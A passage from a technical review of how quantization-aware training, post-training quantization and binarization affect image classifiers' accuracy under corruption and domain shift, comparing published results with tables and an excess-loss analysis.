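Flip probabilities on ImageNet-P also rose as precision fell. For ResNet-18 with DoReFa, the mean rose from 0.098 at full precision to 0.106 at 8 bits, 0.113 at 6, 0.152 at 4 and 0.283 at 2. For ResNet-50 with LSQ, it rose from 0.072 at full precision to 0.079 at 8 bits, 0.111 at 4 and 0.207 at 2. Across the whole grid, the 8-bit networks changed their predictions between 5 and 21 percent more often than their full-precision originals, and the 4-bit networks between 46 and 107 percent more often. Predictions were clearly less stable at 4 bits than at 8, even though accuracy changed little.

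### A loss that hardly depends on the number of bits

Corrupted accuracy rises with bit-width partly because clean accuracy does. Excess loss removes that part by subtracting the cost on clean images. The published accuracies give these values, in points:

| Network | Method | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DoReFa | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| | PACT | – | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
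| | LSQ | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| ResNet-50 | DoReFa | – | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| | PACT | – | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| | LSQ | 3.93 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| RegNetX-600M | DoReFa | – | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| | PACT | – | 1.92 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| | LSQ | – | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV2 | PACT | – | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| | LSQ | – | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

All 36 values are positive, so these networks lost more on corrupted images than on clean ones. This supports the first conclusion, but the 36 results are not independent because they share four full-precision checkpoints.

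The second conclusion is less well supported. The average excess loss is 1.06 points at 8 bits, 1.07 at 6 and 1.43 at 4. With LSQ, it hardly changes between 8 and 4 bits on the two ResNets. Most of the average excess at 4 bits is already present at 8, whereas an excess caused entirely by rounding should be tiny at 8 bits and much larger at 4, where rounding is much coarser. Only PACT has a higher excess loss at 4 bits than at 8 on all four networks, with increases ranging from 0.31 points on ResNet-18 to 1.25 on RegNetX-600M.

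Retraining may account for the part of the excess loss that does not change with bit-width. On clean images, 22 of the 36 quantized networks scored higher than their full-precision originals, but none of those 22 improved on corrupted images. Rounding is unlikely to have produced such consistent gains on clean images, but further training on clean ImageNet pictures could have. For example, the 8-bit LSQ version of ResNet-50 gained 0.91 points on clean images and lost 0.31 on corrupted ones, so most of its 1.22-point excess loss is a clean-image gain that did not carry over to corrupted images.

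Comparing low-bit networks with the 8-bit version from the same method reduces the influence of retraining, because both have gone through QAT. With LSQ, going from 8 bits to 2 lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.34 points on clean images and 5.28 on corrupted ones, so there is no excess loss under corruption. ResNet-50 loses 7.71 and 10.42 points, an excess of 2.71. The ResNet-50 result is the best evidence in the grid that very low precision does extra harm under corruption, but it comes from a single training run. The comparison also assumes that the training recipe was about the same at every bit-width.

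The previous section's rough line for predicting corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy gives 29.8 percent for the 2-bit ResNet-50, which scored 29.64 percent, and 37.9 percent for the full-precision ResNet-50, which scored 40.37 percent. The 2-bit network is therefore about as robust as an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy, but it seems to have lost the extra robustness that put the full-precision network above its predicted score.

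Excess loss also changes the ranking of architectures. Xiao and colleagues rank the quantized ResNets as most robust, followed by RegNetX-600M and then MobileNetV2. But ResNet-50 already had the highest corrupted accuracy and the smallest relative drop at full precision, while MobileNetV2 had the largest relative drop. At 8 bits, RegNetX-600M had the smallest excess loss (0.67 to 0.73 points), followed by MobileNetV2 (0.87 to 0.91), ResNet-50 (1.01 to 1.22) and ResNet-18 (1.33 to 1.53). The compact networks were less accurate under corruption than ResNet-50, but 8-bit QAT did not make them unusually fragile.

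### A clue from image resizing

The change of resizing method described in the previous section was one of a larger set of tests. Xiao and colleagues tried three programs for decoding JPEG files and eleven ways of resizing the result, from the image libraries Pillow and OpenCV. Decoding made almost no difference. For every ResNet-18 they tested, the best and worst decoders were within 0.3 points of each other. Resizing mattered much more, as these ResNet-18 accuracies show:

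| Resizing method | Full precision | LSQ, 8 bits | LSQ, 4 bits | LSQ, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear | 70.21% | 70.73% | 69.82% | 65.01% |
| OpenCV, area | 70.71% | 70.73% | 69.76% | 64.95% |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 70.82% | 69.67% | 68.71% | 63.58% |
| OpenCV, Lanczos | 70.21% | 67.09% | 66.51% | 61.56% |
| Pillow, nearest neighbour | 69.15% | 66.07% | 64.79% | 59.48% |

The full-precision network lost only about one point when resizing switched from Pillow's bilinear method to nearest neighbour, but the LSQ versions lost 4.66 points at 8 bits, 5.03 at 4 and 5.53 at 2. Again, most of the difference from full precision was already present at 8 bits.

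The full-precision network did better with OpenCV's bilinear method than with Pillow's, but all eleven quantized ResNet-18 networks did better with Pillow's. When Pillow shrinks a picture with this method, it averages over a wider area, which smooths fine detail. OpenCV's area method also averages, but its bilinear and Lanczos methods use only a few neighbouring pixels and leave more jagged detail. The quantized networks did well with the smoothing methods and worse with the others. 8-bit rounding is an unlikely reason for a change in which bilinear method works better, whereas fine-tuning on smoothly resized pictures would easily explain it.

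Moving from 4 to 8 bits also doesn't reduce the variation in accuracy across all 14 decoding and resizing settings. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.49 points at full precision, between 1.60 and 1.71 at 4 bits, and between 1.69 and 1.76 at 8 bits. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a short forerunner of the larger study, recommends using the same preprocessing in training and deployment, which is sound advice for any of these networks, including the 8-bit ones.

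Retraining may cause part of the excess loss on corrupted images, but this is an inference from the published tables. The grid lacks the control that would test it directly, a full-precision network with the same fine-tuning. If that network also gained accuracy on clean images and lost it on corrupted ones, the training would be responsible. Clipping is another possible cause, since a quantizer can clip large activations at 8 bits as well as at 4. A second control that clipped activations without rounding them would separate the effects of clipping and rounding.

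### Fine-tuning can also help

More training does not always make a network less robust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) adapted ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed them in 15 ways. They calculated mCE relative to each uncompressed network, which therefore scores 100, and lower is better. The table gives averages over the three networks for some of the versions. Two of these versions combine QAT with clustering, which makes the weights share a small set of values.

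| Version | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C mCE | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 100 | 69.1% | 100 |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 88.2% | 88.0 | 70.1% | 98.0 |
| QAT, before 8-bit conversion | 88.3% | 88.1 | 72.7% | 94.6 |
| QAT, after 8-bit conversion | 73.5% | 141.8 | 58.5% | 117.2 |
| QAT with clustering, before conversion | 87.3% | 89.9 | 70.3% | 98.7 |
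| QAT with clustering, after conversion | 87.4% | 89.7 | 70.2% | 98.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, QAT and pruning lowered mCE by almost the same amount, though QAT simulates rounding and pruning sets half of the weights to zero. Both methods include fine-tuning, which is the most likely reason for the improvement. The original networks had room to improve, with an average clean accuracy of 85.2 percent on an easy ten-class task. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness, but they did not give their baseline the additional training. QAT cut the average clean error by about a fifth, from 14.8 to 11.7 percent, but the corrupted error by only about an eighth. Retraining also helped more on clean images in the ImageNet grid.

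Plain QAT networks did very badly after the software converted them to 8-bit integers. ResNet-50's mCE on CIFAR-10-C reached 201.7, about twice as many errors as the original. Conversion made practically no difference after QAT with clustering, so a fault in that particular conversion seems a more likely cause than 8-bit arithmetic in general. Clean accuracy also fell by about 14 points, so an ordinary test of the converted network would have caught the problem.

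### Training both versions from scratch

Another way to deal with the extra training is to train both models from scratch. *CoDA* (Kwon, Gong and colleagues, 2025) did this with full-precision and quantized ResNets, using the same architecture and data pipeline for both. It used LSQ and a second QAT method, LQ, which learns a set of permitted values that need not be evenly spaced. Its ImageNet-C tests used severity 3 and a single random seed. The accuracies below are for networks that were not adapted to the corrupted images. DeepAugment, used in two of the rows, distorts training pictures by passing them through altered image-processing networks.

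| Network and training | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, LSQ | 22.36% | 20.15% | 19.90% | 16.25% |
| ResNet-18, LQ | 22.36% | 21.11% | 20.89% | 18.66% |
| ResNet-50, LSQ | 27.74% | 22.58% | 21.57% | 19.76% |
| ResNet-50, LQ | 27.74% | 15.70% | 22.96% | 22.23% |
| ResNet-18, LSQ with DeepAugment | 41.29% | 32.59% | 32.46% | 27.74% |
| ResNet-50, LSQ with DeepAugment | 51.91% | 40.77% | 39.36% | 32.97% |

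The pattern resembles the one in the earlier grid. With LSQ, ResNet-50 loses 5.16 points between full precision and 8 bits, but only 1.01 between 8 and 4 bits. Extra training cannot explain this, since every network started from scratch. But the comparison only partly controls for differences in training. QAT changes how a network learns, because it uses approximate gradients for the rounding step, and Kwon and colleagues used each quantization method's own published settings. The 8-bit LQ version of ResNet-50 also scored well below the 2-bit version, which again suggests that something went wrong in training.

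Kwon and colleagues also give clean accuracies for the 2-bit ResNet-50 networks, so their excess loss can be calculated. Quantization with LSQ lowered accuracy by 6.82 points on clean images (from 66.96 to 60.14 percent) and by 7.98 points on corrupted ones, an excess loss of 1.16 points. With LQ the excess was 1.90 points. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, however, the smaller ResNet-26 had a negative excess loss at 2 bits, −0.53 points with LSQ and −1.78 with LQ. The 2-bit LQ network scored slightly higher on the corrupted images than the full-precision one, 54.35 against 53.86 percent. These scores are far above chance, so a floor effect does not explain the negative excess losses. Results from small images evidently do not transfer reliably to ImageNet.

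Training data made a larger difference than precision. The 2-bit ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment reached 32.97 percent on ImageNet-C, while the full-precision network trained without it reached 27.74 percent. This supports Xiao and colleagues' advice to use distorted pictures in training. But DeepAugment raised the full-precision network's score by 24.17 points and the 2-bit network's by 13.21, which widened the gap between them.

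*CoDA* is a method for making quantized networks more robust. It trains them on images filtered to remove the finest detail, then updates their normalization statistics as new images arrive on the device. The filtered training alone raised the CIFAR-10-C accuracy of a 2-bit LSQ ResNet-26 from 50.15 to 65.45 percent, but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.29 points. On ImageNet-C, a 2-bit LSQ ResNet-50 gained only 1.06 points, about half the full-precision network's gain. When the statistics were also updated, using 64 images at a time, the 2-bit network reached 35.22 percent and the full-precision network 40.73 percent.

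Another test used photographs taken by a physical camera under six lighting conditions. Without adaptation, ResNet-50 scored 13.46 percent at full precision, 10.41 at 8 bits, 11.30 at 4 and 10.97 at 2. All the quantized networks did worse than the full-precision one, and the 8-bit network did worst. All four scores are very low, and the quantized networks differ by less than a point, so their ranking may be due to chance. Still, the results provide no evidence that accuracy in poor light rises steadily with the number of bits.

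Evidence on vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, is more favourable to quantization. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), which includes a QAT method based on LSQ, reports that quantization made these models more robust to synthetic noise and blur, but consistently less accurate on ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (sketches). The ResNets above showed no such gain on ImageNet-C, so this result should not be generalized to convolutional networks.

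### One-bit networks

Networks with 1-bit weights and activations should suffer most from corruption if low precision is harmful in itself. These binarized networks replace each weight and activation with its sign, +1 or −1, often with a scaling factor, so that a chip can use fast bitwise operations instead of multiplication. *BiBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight binarization methods, including a 1-bit version of DoReFa, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C.

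For each corruption test k, they divided the full-precision network's drop in accuracy, D_F, by the binarized network's drop, D_B. Both drops are measured in points from the network's own clean accuracy. The overall score combines the ratios for all K tests:

score = √( (1/K) · Σₖ [ D_F(k) / D_B(k) ]² )

A score of 100 percent means that the binarized and full-precision networks dropped by roughly the same amount, and a lower score means that the binarized network lost more. The eight methods averaged about 95 percent, ranging from 81.43 for DoReFa to 103.29 for ReCU, and two scored above 100. If the full-precision network drops by 20 points, a score of 95 means that the binarized network loses about one point more.

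Qin and colleagues conclude that binarized networks are about as robust to corruption as full-precision ones. This seems to contradict the findings of Xiao and colleagues, although Haotong Qin is an author of both papers. Much of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure robustness. The 2-bit DoReFa ResNet-18 would score 98 percent by the formula above, which Qin and colleagues would presumably call comparable robustness. Xiao and colleagues use the same network's relative drop as their main example of vulnerability. A binarized network with a score near 100 is still less accurate on corrupted images than its full-precision counterpart if it starts from a lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the eight methods kept between 94.5 and 96.7 percent of the full-precision clean accuracy.

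Qin and colleagues attribute the robustness to the width of the quantizer's intervals. A sign function has only two intervals, so a small disturbance usually leaves an activation in the same interval. Interval width alone cannot explain the results, however, because all eight methods use a sign function and their scores differ by more than 20 percentage points. The methods also differ in their scaling factors and in how they approximate gradients during training.

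The 1-bit results are also limited in scope. Qin and colleagues did not test the same methods on ImageNet-C, and on ImageNet the methods kept only 75 to 79 percent of the full-precision clean accuracy, a far larger loss than on CIFAR-10. Their binarized networks also started from pretrained full-precision networks and then trained for as many epochs as those networks had, so these results, too, combine the effects of low precision and extra training.

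## Networks converted or compressed after training

Because PTQ adds no training, any excess loss must come from the conversion itself, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the QAT results. Two recent studies of compressed networks report opposite main findings. *Recti-Q*, from July 2026, reports that rounding weights to 4 bits barely affects accuracy on clean images but seriously reduces it on corrupted ones. Da Silva and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that compression generally preserves or improves robustness, but most of their compressed networks had extra training. In both studies, converting a trained network and doing nothing else increased errors on corrupted images.

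### Four-bit weights in a vision transformer

The networks in *Recti-Q* have 4-bit weights and floating-point activations. The conversion uses half-quadratic quantization, an optimization method that needs no calibration images. Any harm from the conversion must therefore come from the rounded weights, since there is no calibration on clean images and no clipping of unusual activations.

The main test model is DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The table gives its accuracy on clean ImageNet images and under four corruptions at severity 5.

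| Test images | Full precision | 4-bit weights | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% | 78.94% | 0.91 | – |
| Contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 5.62 | 4.71 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 4.30 | 3.39 |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 4.06 | 3.15 |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 3.90 | 2.99 |

By every measure, quantization harms this 4-bit network more on corrupted images than on clean ones, whereas the result for the 2-bit ResNet-18 discussed earlier depended on the measure. The 4-bit network keeps 98.9 percent of the full-precision accuracy on clean images but only 86 to 88 percent on these corrupted ones. Even the error factor, which tends to make quantized models look robust, rises from 1.05 on clean images to between 1.06 and 1.09 on the four corruptions.

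However, these four corruptions are selected worst cases at the highest severity, and the average loss over all 15 would be lower. As a rough calculation, if the loss on each of the other eleven were 0.91 points, the same as on clean images, the average loss at severity 5 would be 1.86 points, an excess of 0.95 over clean images. If the loss on each were nearly as large as on impulse noise, the excess would be about 3.1 points. The gap between the two models is also smaller at severities 1 and 3. The results are therefore good evidence that 4-bit weights can do extra harm under corruption, but not that the typical harm is 4 or 5 points.

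*Recti-Q* also includes ResNet-50, whose accuracy under severe impulse noise fell by only 0.15 points, from 19.83 to 19.68 percent. This result is hardly a test of whether convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit weights better than transformers do, because most of ResNet-50's weights must have stayed at full precision. DeiT-S shrank from 84.17 to 26.16 MB, while ResNet-50 shrank only from 97.79 to 91.02 MB. ResNet-50's saving of 6.77 MB is almost exactly what 4-bit storage of the final layer alone would produce, since cutting that layer's 2,048 × 1,000 weights from 32 bits to 4 saves about 6.8 MB.

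Results at lower bit-widths are more informative. The third column below averages the four corruptions in the previous table.

| DeiT-S weights | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy on the four corruptions | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.85% | 33.96% | 0 |
| 4 bits | 78.94% | 29.49% | 3.6 |
| 3 bits | 73.61% | 12.05% | 15.7 |
| 2 bits | 4.61% | 0.21% | −41.5 |

At 3 bits the network still classifies nearly three-quarters of clean images correctly, but it loses almost two-thirds of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. At 2 bits it fails on both, and its excess loss is negative only because its accuracy before quantization was far higher on clean images. Among the QAT networks in the previous section, excess loss was nearly the same at 8 and 6 bits and only a little higher at 4. Here it more than quadruples between 4 and 3 bits, as one would expect if coarse rounding caused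 it. Because there was no retraining to complicate the comparison, this is stronger evidence that rounding and corruption interact than anything in the QAT results, although it comes from one network and four chosen corruptions.

### Repairing the converted network

*Recti-Q* is also the name of a repair method. It leaves the quantized network unchanged and trains a small adapter beside the final layer. If u is the list of features that enters the final layer and W_q is that layer's quantized weight matrix, the new class scores are

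z = W_q u + (α/r) · B A u

The matrix A reduces the features to r numbers, and B turns these into a correction for each class. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. With r = 64, the adapter adds about 0.34 MB to DeiT-S. Training uses 5 percent of ImageNet's training pictures, all uncorrupted, for five epochs (passes through the data). The repaired network can also be trained to produce class probabilities similar to those of the full-precision network.

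On severe contrast changes, the adapter raised DeiT-S's accuracy from 33.84 to 36.52 percent, recovering 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost. On the three kinds of noise, it recovered only 0.27 to 0.42 points, 7 to 10 percent of the loss. It raised mean accuracy over the four corruptions by 2.19 points at 3 bits, to 14.24 percent, but by only 0.12 points at 2 bits. An adapter at the final layer can only rework the features it receives, so it cannot restore information that earlier layers have lost.

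The ResNet-50 result casts doubt on whether the adapter specifically repairs quantization damage. Quantization had lowered the network's accuracy under impulse noise by only 0.15 points, but the adapter raised it to 27.04 percent, more than seven points above the full-precision network. Nearly all of that gain must have another cause, most likely the additional training of the final layer. Testing a full-precision network with the same adapter would show how much of DeiT-S's recovery also comes from training.

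Other tests used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches showing the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train on three of these styles, or domains, and test on the fourth. With 4-bit weights, DeiT-S's accuracy on sketches fell from 68.59 to 64.57 percent, and the adapter raised it to 65.74. An adapter that worked on the final class scores instead of the features gave no improvement. On cartoons and paintings, the smaller DeiT-Tiny with an adapter exceeded its full-precision original by about a quarter of a point. These results, too, are the worst cases for quantization, and the accuracy given for each is the best of three settings for the teacher's influence. Without a teacher, the gain for DeiT-S on sketches was only 0.08 points.

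The adapter's practical advantage is its small size. With r = 4, it takes up about 6 KB and still gained 0.77 points on sketches, so a robot's operator could send it over a slow connection without replacing the whole network.

### Sixteen versions of the same networks

Da Silva and colleagues applied pruning, clustering (with 16 shared values) and QAT, alone and in every combination, to three networks. Including the original, this gives eight versions of each network, and converting each version to 8-bit integers gives another eight. The previous section gave results for some of these 16. Comparing each version with its converted copy separates the effect of conversion from that of the earlier steps. The numbers are average mCE scores, with the original at 100.

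| Version | CIFAR-10-C, before conversion | After | CIFAR-100-C, before conversion | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 105.5 | 100 | 109.0 |
| Pruned | 88.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 105.4 |
| Clustered | 89.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 103.6 |
| Pruned and clustered | 88.9 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 102.6 |
| QAT | 88.1 | 141.8 | 94.6 | 117.2 |
| Clustered, with QAT | 89.9 | 89.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Pruned, with QAT | 88.9 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
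| Pruned and clustered, with QAT | 92.2 | 92.1 | 100.5 | 101.2 |

The argument that compression preserves or improves robustness rests on three premises:

1. On each dataset, 69 percent of the compressed networks had an mCE no higher than the original's.
2. A lower mCE means a more robust network.
3. Compression caused the change in mCE.

The count is correct, but the 15 compressed versions are not equally relevant to the question. Fourteen of them include fine-tuning, because pruning, clustering and QAT all retrain the network. Only the plain 8-bit copy of the original shows the effect of conversion alone. Its mCE rose on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100-C it rose for all three architectures.

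A lower mean corruption error (mCE) does not necessarily mean that a network resists corruption better, because the score also falls when a network becomes more accurate in general. The lowest mCE on CIFAR-10-C, 76.7, came from a ResNet-50 after pruning, clustering, quantization-aware training (QAT) and conversion. Its clean accuracy also rose, from about 88 to 92.67 percent. Its errors fell by about 39 percent on clean images but only 23 percent on corrupted ones, so the network improved on both without becoming especially resistant to corruption.

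The causal premise is the weakest because the fine-tuning was unmatched and could run for up to 30 further epochs. In the table, the improvements also appear before conversion. Converting the pruned and clustered networks without QAT raised their mCE by 3 to 8 points. After QAT combined with pruning or clustering, conversion changed mCE by less than one point. Conversion did not lower mCE by more than 0.2 points in any row.

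The published scores for plain 8-bit conversion are ratios, so they do not directly show how much more accuracy it cost on corrupted images than on clean ones. They can still be used to calculate the original network's corrupted-image error rate at which the two losses would be equal. On CIFAR-10, conversion lowered average clean accuracy by 1.0 point and raised corrupted errors by 5.5 percent. The loss on corrupted images was therefore larger if the original network misclassified more than about 18 percent of them, which is likely because it misclassified 14.8 percent of the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points and corrupted errors rose by 9 percent, which puts the break-even error rate at about 52 percent. The loss on corrupted images there could be slightly larger than the loss on clean ones, equal to it or smaller.

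The study therefore shows that an 8-bit network can handle corrupted images better than the full-precision network it replaces, if its training also improves. An engineer could reasonably choose such a network, particularly as the most compressed version was about eight times smaller. But the results do not show that lower precision improved robustness, and they provide little evidence about bit-widths below 8. The closest evidence comes from clustering, which limited weights to 16 values, so each needs only 4 bits. The clustered networks had a lower mCE than the originals, but they were also fine-tuned, unlike the 4-bit DeiT-S.

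### What earlier studies found about individual predictions

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, because a compressed network may correct some of the original network's mistakes while making new ones. Hooker and colleagues studied this in 2019 with sets of 30 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. For each of the 50,000 test images, they compared the uncompressed networks' most common label with the compressed networks' most common label. They also tested whether each class's accuracy changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

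| Compression | Clean accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| Half of the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90 percent of the weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

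The 16-bit row is a useful control because 16-bit floating point involves very little rounding. With 1,000 classes and a 5 percent significance threshold, about 50 classes would appear to change by chance, close to the 58 in that row. That row's 2,019 changed labels probably also come mostly from random differences between sets of networks. Compared with this control, 8-bit quantization affected 61 to 86 more classes and changed the usual label of 74 to 174 more images. Its effect on ordinary pictures was small but uneven across classes.

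Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 pictures, only some of which pruning had affected. The affected pictures were much more likely to require a fine distinction between similar classes (43.55 percent, against 8.9 percent of unaffected pictures), to show several objects (59.15 against 39.53) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20.05 against 8.90). They were no more likely to be blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted (13.72 against 14.37). The study chose the pictures by comparing pruned networks with unpruned ones, so these percentages do not describe quantization.

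The same applies to the study's ImageNet-C results, which cover only pruned networks. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.08 points on clean images and by 16.94 points under impulse noise. This result is not evidence that quantized networks are fragile, although papers on compression sometimes group pruning and quantization together.

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested quantization directly in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*. They converted eight networks with Google's TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML, at 8 and 16 bits, and tested them on altered images and text. Accuracy rose after conversion in 86 of 292 comparisons under synthetic corruption. The largest changes in either direction included a loss of 2.67 points under Gaussian noise and a gain of 1.98 points under zoom blur, both for the same 8-bit ResNet-20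 on CIFAR-10-C.

Averaging their results over all 19 corruptions gives the excess loss of each 8-bit network on CIFAR-10-C:

| Network | Core ML | TensorFlow Lite |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Network in Network | 0.05 | −0.76 |

These values show no consistent extra harm from 8-bit PTQ, whereas all the 8-bit QAT networks in the ImageNet grid had an excess loss, averaging about one point. The difference is consistent with retraining being a cause of that excess, though CIFAR-10-C is a different and partly milder test.

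Hu and colleagues also counted disagreements, the inputs for which a network and its converted copy gave different answers. Shifted data produced more disagreements than ordinary test data in 82 percent of comparisons. For ResNet-20 converted to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, however, the clean test set produced 456 disagreements, and 18 of the 19 corrupted sets produced fewer. Disagreements were most common where the network gave its two most likely classes similar probabilities. Retraining on the disagreements removed most of them but created others. For Network in Network, the total fell only from 540 to 401, and 354 of those were new.

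Natural changes also gave mixed results. On photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, an 8-bit ResNet-50 gained 1.09 points with TensorFlow Lite but lost 0.33 with Core ML. DenseNet-121 with TensorFlow Lite lost 10.91 points on these photographs and 18.96 on those from familiar cameras, so an ordinary test would reveal that the conversion had failed.

### The case for quantization noise

Some researchers argue that quantization can make networks more robust. Their argument concerns domain generalization, in which a network trains on several kinds of picture, such as photographs and paintings, and must then classify another kind, such as sketches. A network may fit its training domains too closely. Adding noise to the weights during training is an established way to discourage this, and quantization adds such noise. *QGen* (2024) developed a theoretical model in which quantization acts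 as a form of regularization, meaning a constraint that reduces overfitting. *QT-DoG* (Javed, Le and Salzmann, 2024) applied the idea to domain generalization.

Let L(w) be the training loss for weights w, and let Δ be the rounding errors. For small errors,

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their current values. If the errors are independent and evenly distributed between −s/2 and s/2, the middle term averages to zero. With the mean squared error of s²/12 derived earlier, the expected increase in loss is

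(s²/24) · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ

QAT minimizes the loss of the rounded network, which effectively penalizes curvature and favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. A new domain changes the loss surface, and a network in a wide, flat region is more likely to keep a low loss than one in a narrow region. The formula also explains why an intermediate bit-width might work best. Removing one bit roughly doubles s and so quadruples the penalty, which eventually becomes strong enough to prevent the network from fitting the data.

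The experiments support several steps of this argument. Javed and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 7-bit weights and found flatter solutions than ordinary training produced. Accuracy on unseen domains rose by 1.0 to 4.6 points on all five image collections they tested. Six and eight bits also helped, but less than seven. The method also raised a vision transformer's accuracy on PACS from 84.3 to 86.2 percent. Quantization began partway through a training schedule of the same length as the ordinary network's, so extra training does not explain these gains. In this respect the comparison is better controlled than the one by Da Silva and colleagues.

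For networks converted after training, the most important result is a comparison of three 7-bit methods on PACS:

| Method | Familiar domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 96.6% | 84.7% |
| PTQ (Optimal Brain Compression) | 96.8% | 83.7% |
| QAT (Incremental Network Quantization) | 97.1% | 87.4% |
| QAT (LSQ) | 97.3% | 87.8% |

The formula explains why QAT helped and PTQ did not. During QAT, the curvature term is a penalty that the optimizer can reduce by moving to a flatter region. After training, the weights can no longer move in response, so the term only increases the loss. Even if this argument is correct, it gives no reason to expect that rounding a finished network's weights will make it more robust.

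The size of the QAT benefit also depends on the measure. LSQ gained 3.1 points on the unseen domain and 0.7 on familiar ones, so its excess loss was −2.4 points. But it reduced errors by about 20 percent on both, which would also fit a general improvement in the network.

### A reply with the opposite result

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantization Meets OOD* that QAT made networks perform worse on new domains. They quantized both the weights and activations of ResNet-50, whereas Javed and colleagues had quantized only the weights. The table shows their results with LSQ. DomainNet is a large collection of photographs, drawings and other kinds of image, and OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four styles.

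| Collection and bit-width | Familiar domains: full precision → quantized | Unseen domains: full precision → quantized | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, W8A8 | 62.04% → 60.97% | 40.95% → 39.10% | 0.78 |
| DomainNet, W4A4 | 62.04% → 60.95% | 40.95% → 39.14% | 0.72 |
| PACS, W5A5 | 96.42% → 80.07% | 85.29% → 57.38% | 11.56 |
| PACS, W4A4 | 96.42% → 80.44% | 85.29% → 57.40% | 11.91 |
| PACS, W3A3 | 96.42% → 77.39% | 85.29% → 54.35% | 11.91 |
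| OfficeHome, W3A3 | 78.44% → 59.58% | 60.31% → 38.15% | 3.30 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the contradiction to pretraining. Javed and colleagues started from a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which may leak information about the supposedly unseen domains, while Jiang and colleagues used a network pretrained without labels. When they switched to ImageNet pretraining, their 4-bit network's accuracy on unseen paintings rose from 51.07 to 76.51 percent. Pretraining therefore matters a great deal, but showing that it reverses the effect of quantization would also require the full-precision score with the same pretraining, since better pretraining could raise both scores.

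The large losses on PACS and DomainNet may come partly from the training procedure. The excess loss hardly changes with bit-width, and a 5-bit network loses 16 points even on domains seen in training, which is probably more than rounding alone would cause. Quantized training also lasted 20,000 steps on PACS and 50,000 on DomainNet, compared with 5,000 and 15,000 for the full-precision networks.

Both groups consider flat regions desirable but disagree about whether QAT finds them. Jiang and colleagues plotted a sharper loss surface for a W4A4 network than for the full-precision original. Both observations could be correct, since mild noise in the weights may flatten the solution while coarse rounding of weights and activations disrupts training. *GAQAT* (2024) likewise treats low precision and generalization as conflicting goals and adds a flatness objective to QAT. With a similar objective,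 Jiang and colleagues' 8-bit network reached 41.27 percent on DomainNet's unseen domains, slightly above the full-precision network's 40.95. The full-precision network trained without that objective, so the gain is not evidence that quantization itself helps.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* proposes a benefit of quantization that does not depend on flatness. Rounding overwhelms the weakest components of a network's internal signals, and in convolutional networks these may carry fine texture that makes the network overconfident about unfamiliar images. In ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, quantization increased the separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images by 33.1 percent. This separation measures how well a network recognizes unfamiliar images, which can improve without the network classifying more foggy or noisy images correctly.

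Gains on new domains also may not carry over to image corruption. Sketches lack colour and texture but keep clear outlines, which noise and blur damage. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, LSQ often raised accuracy on clean images but never on corrupted ones, although those networks had quantized activations as well as weights. Comparing 7-bit, weight-only QAT on ImageNet-C with a full-precision network trained on the same schedule would show whether the regularizing effect extends to noise, blur and weather.

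## Which corruptions quantization makes worse

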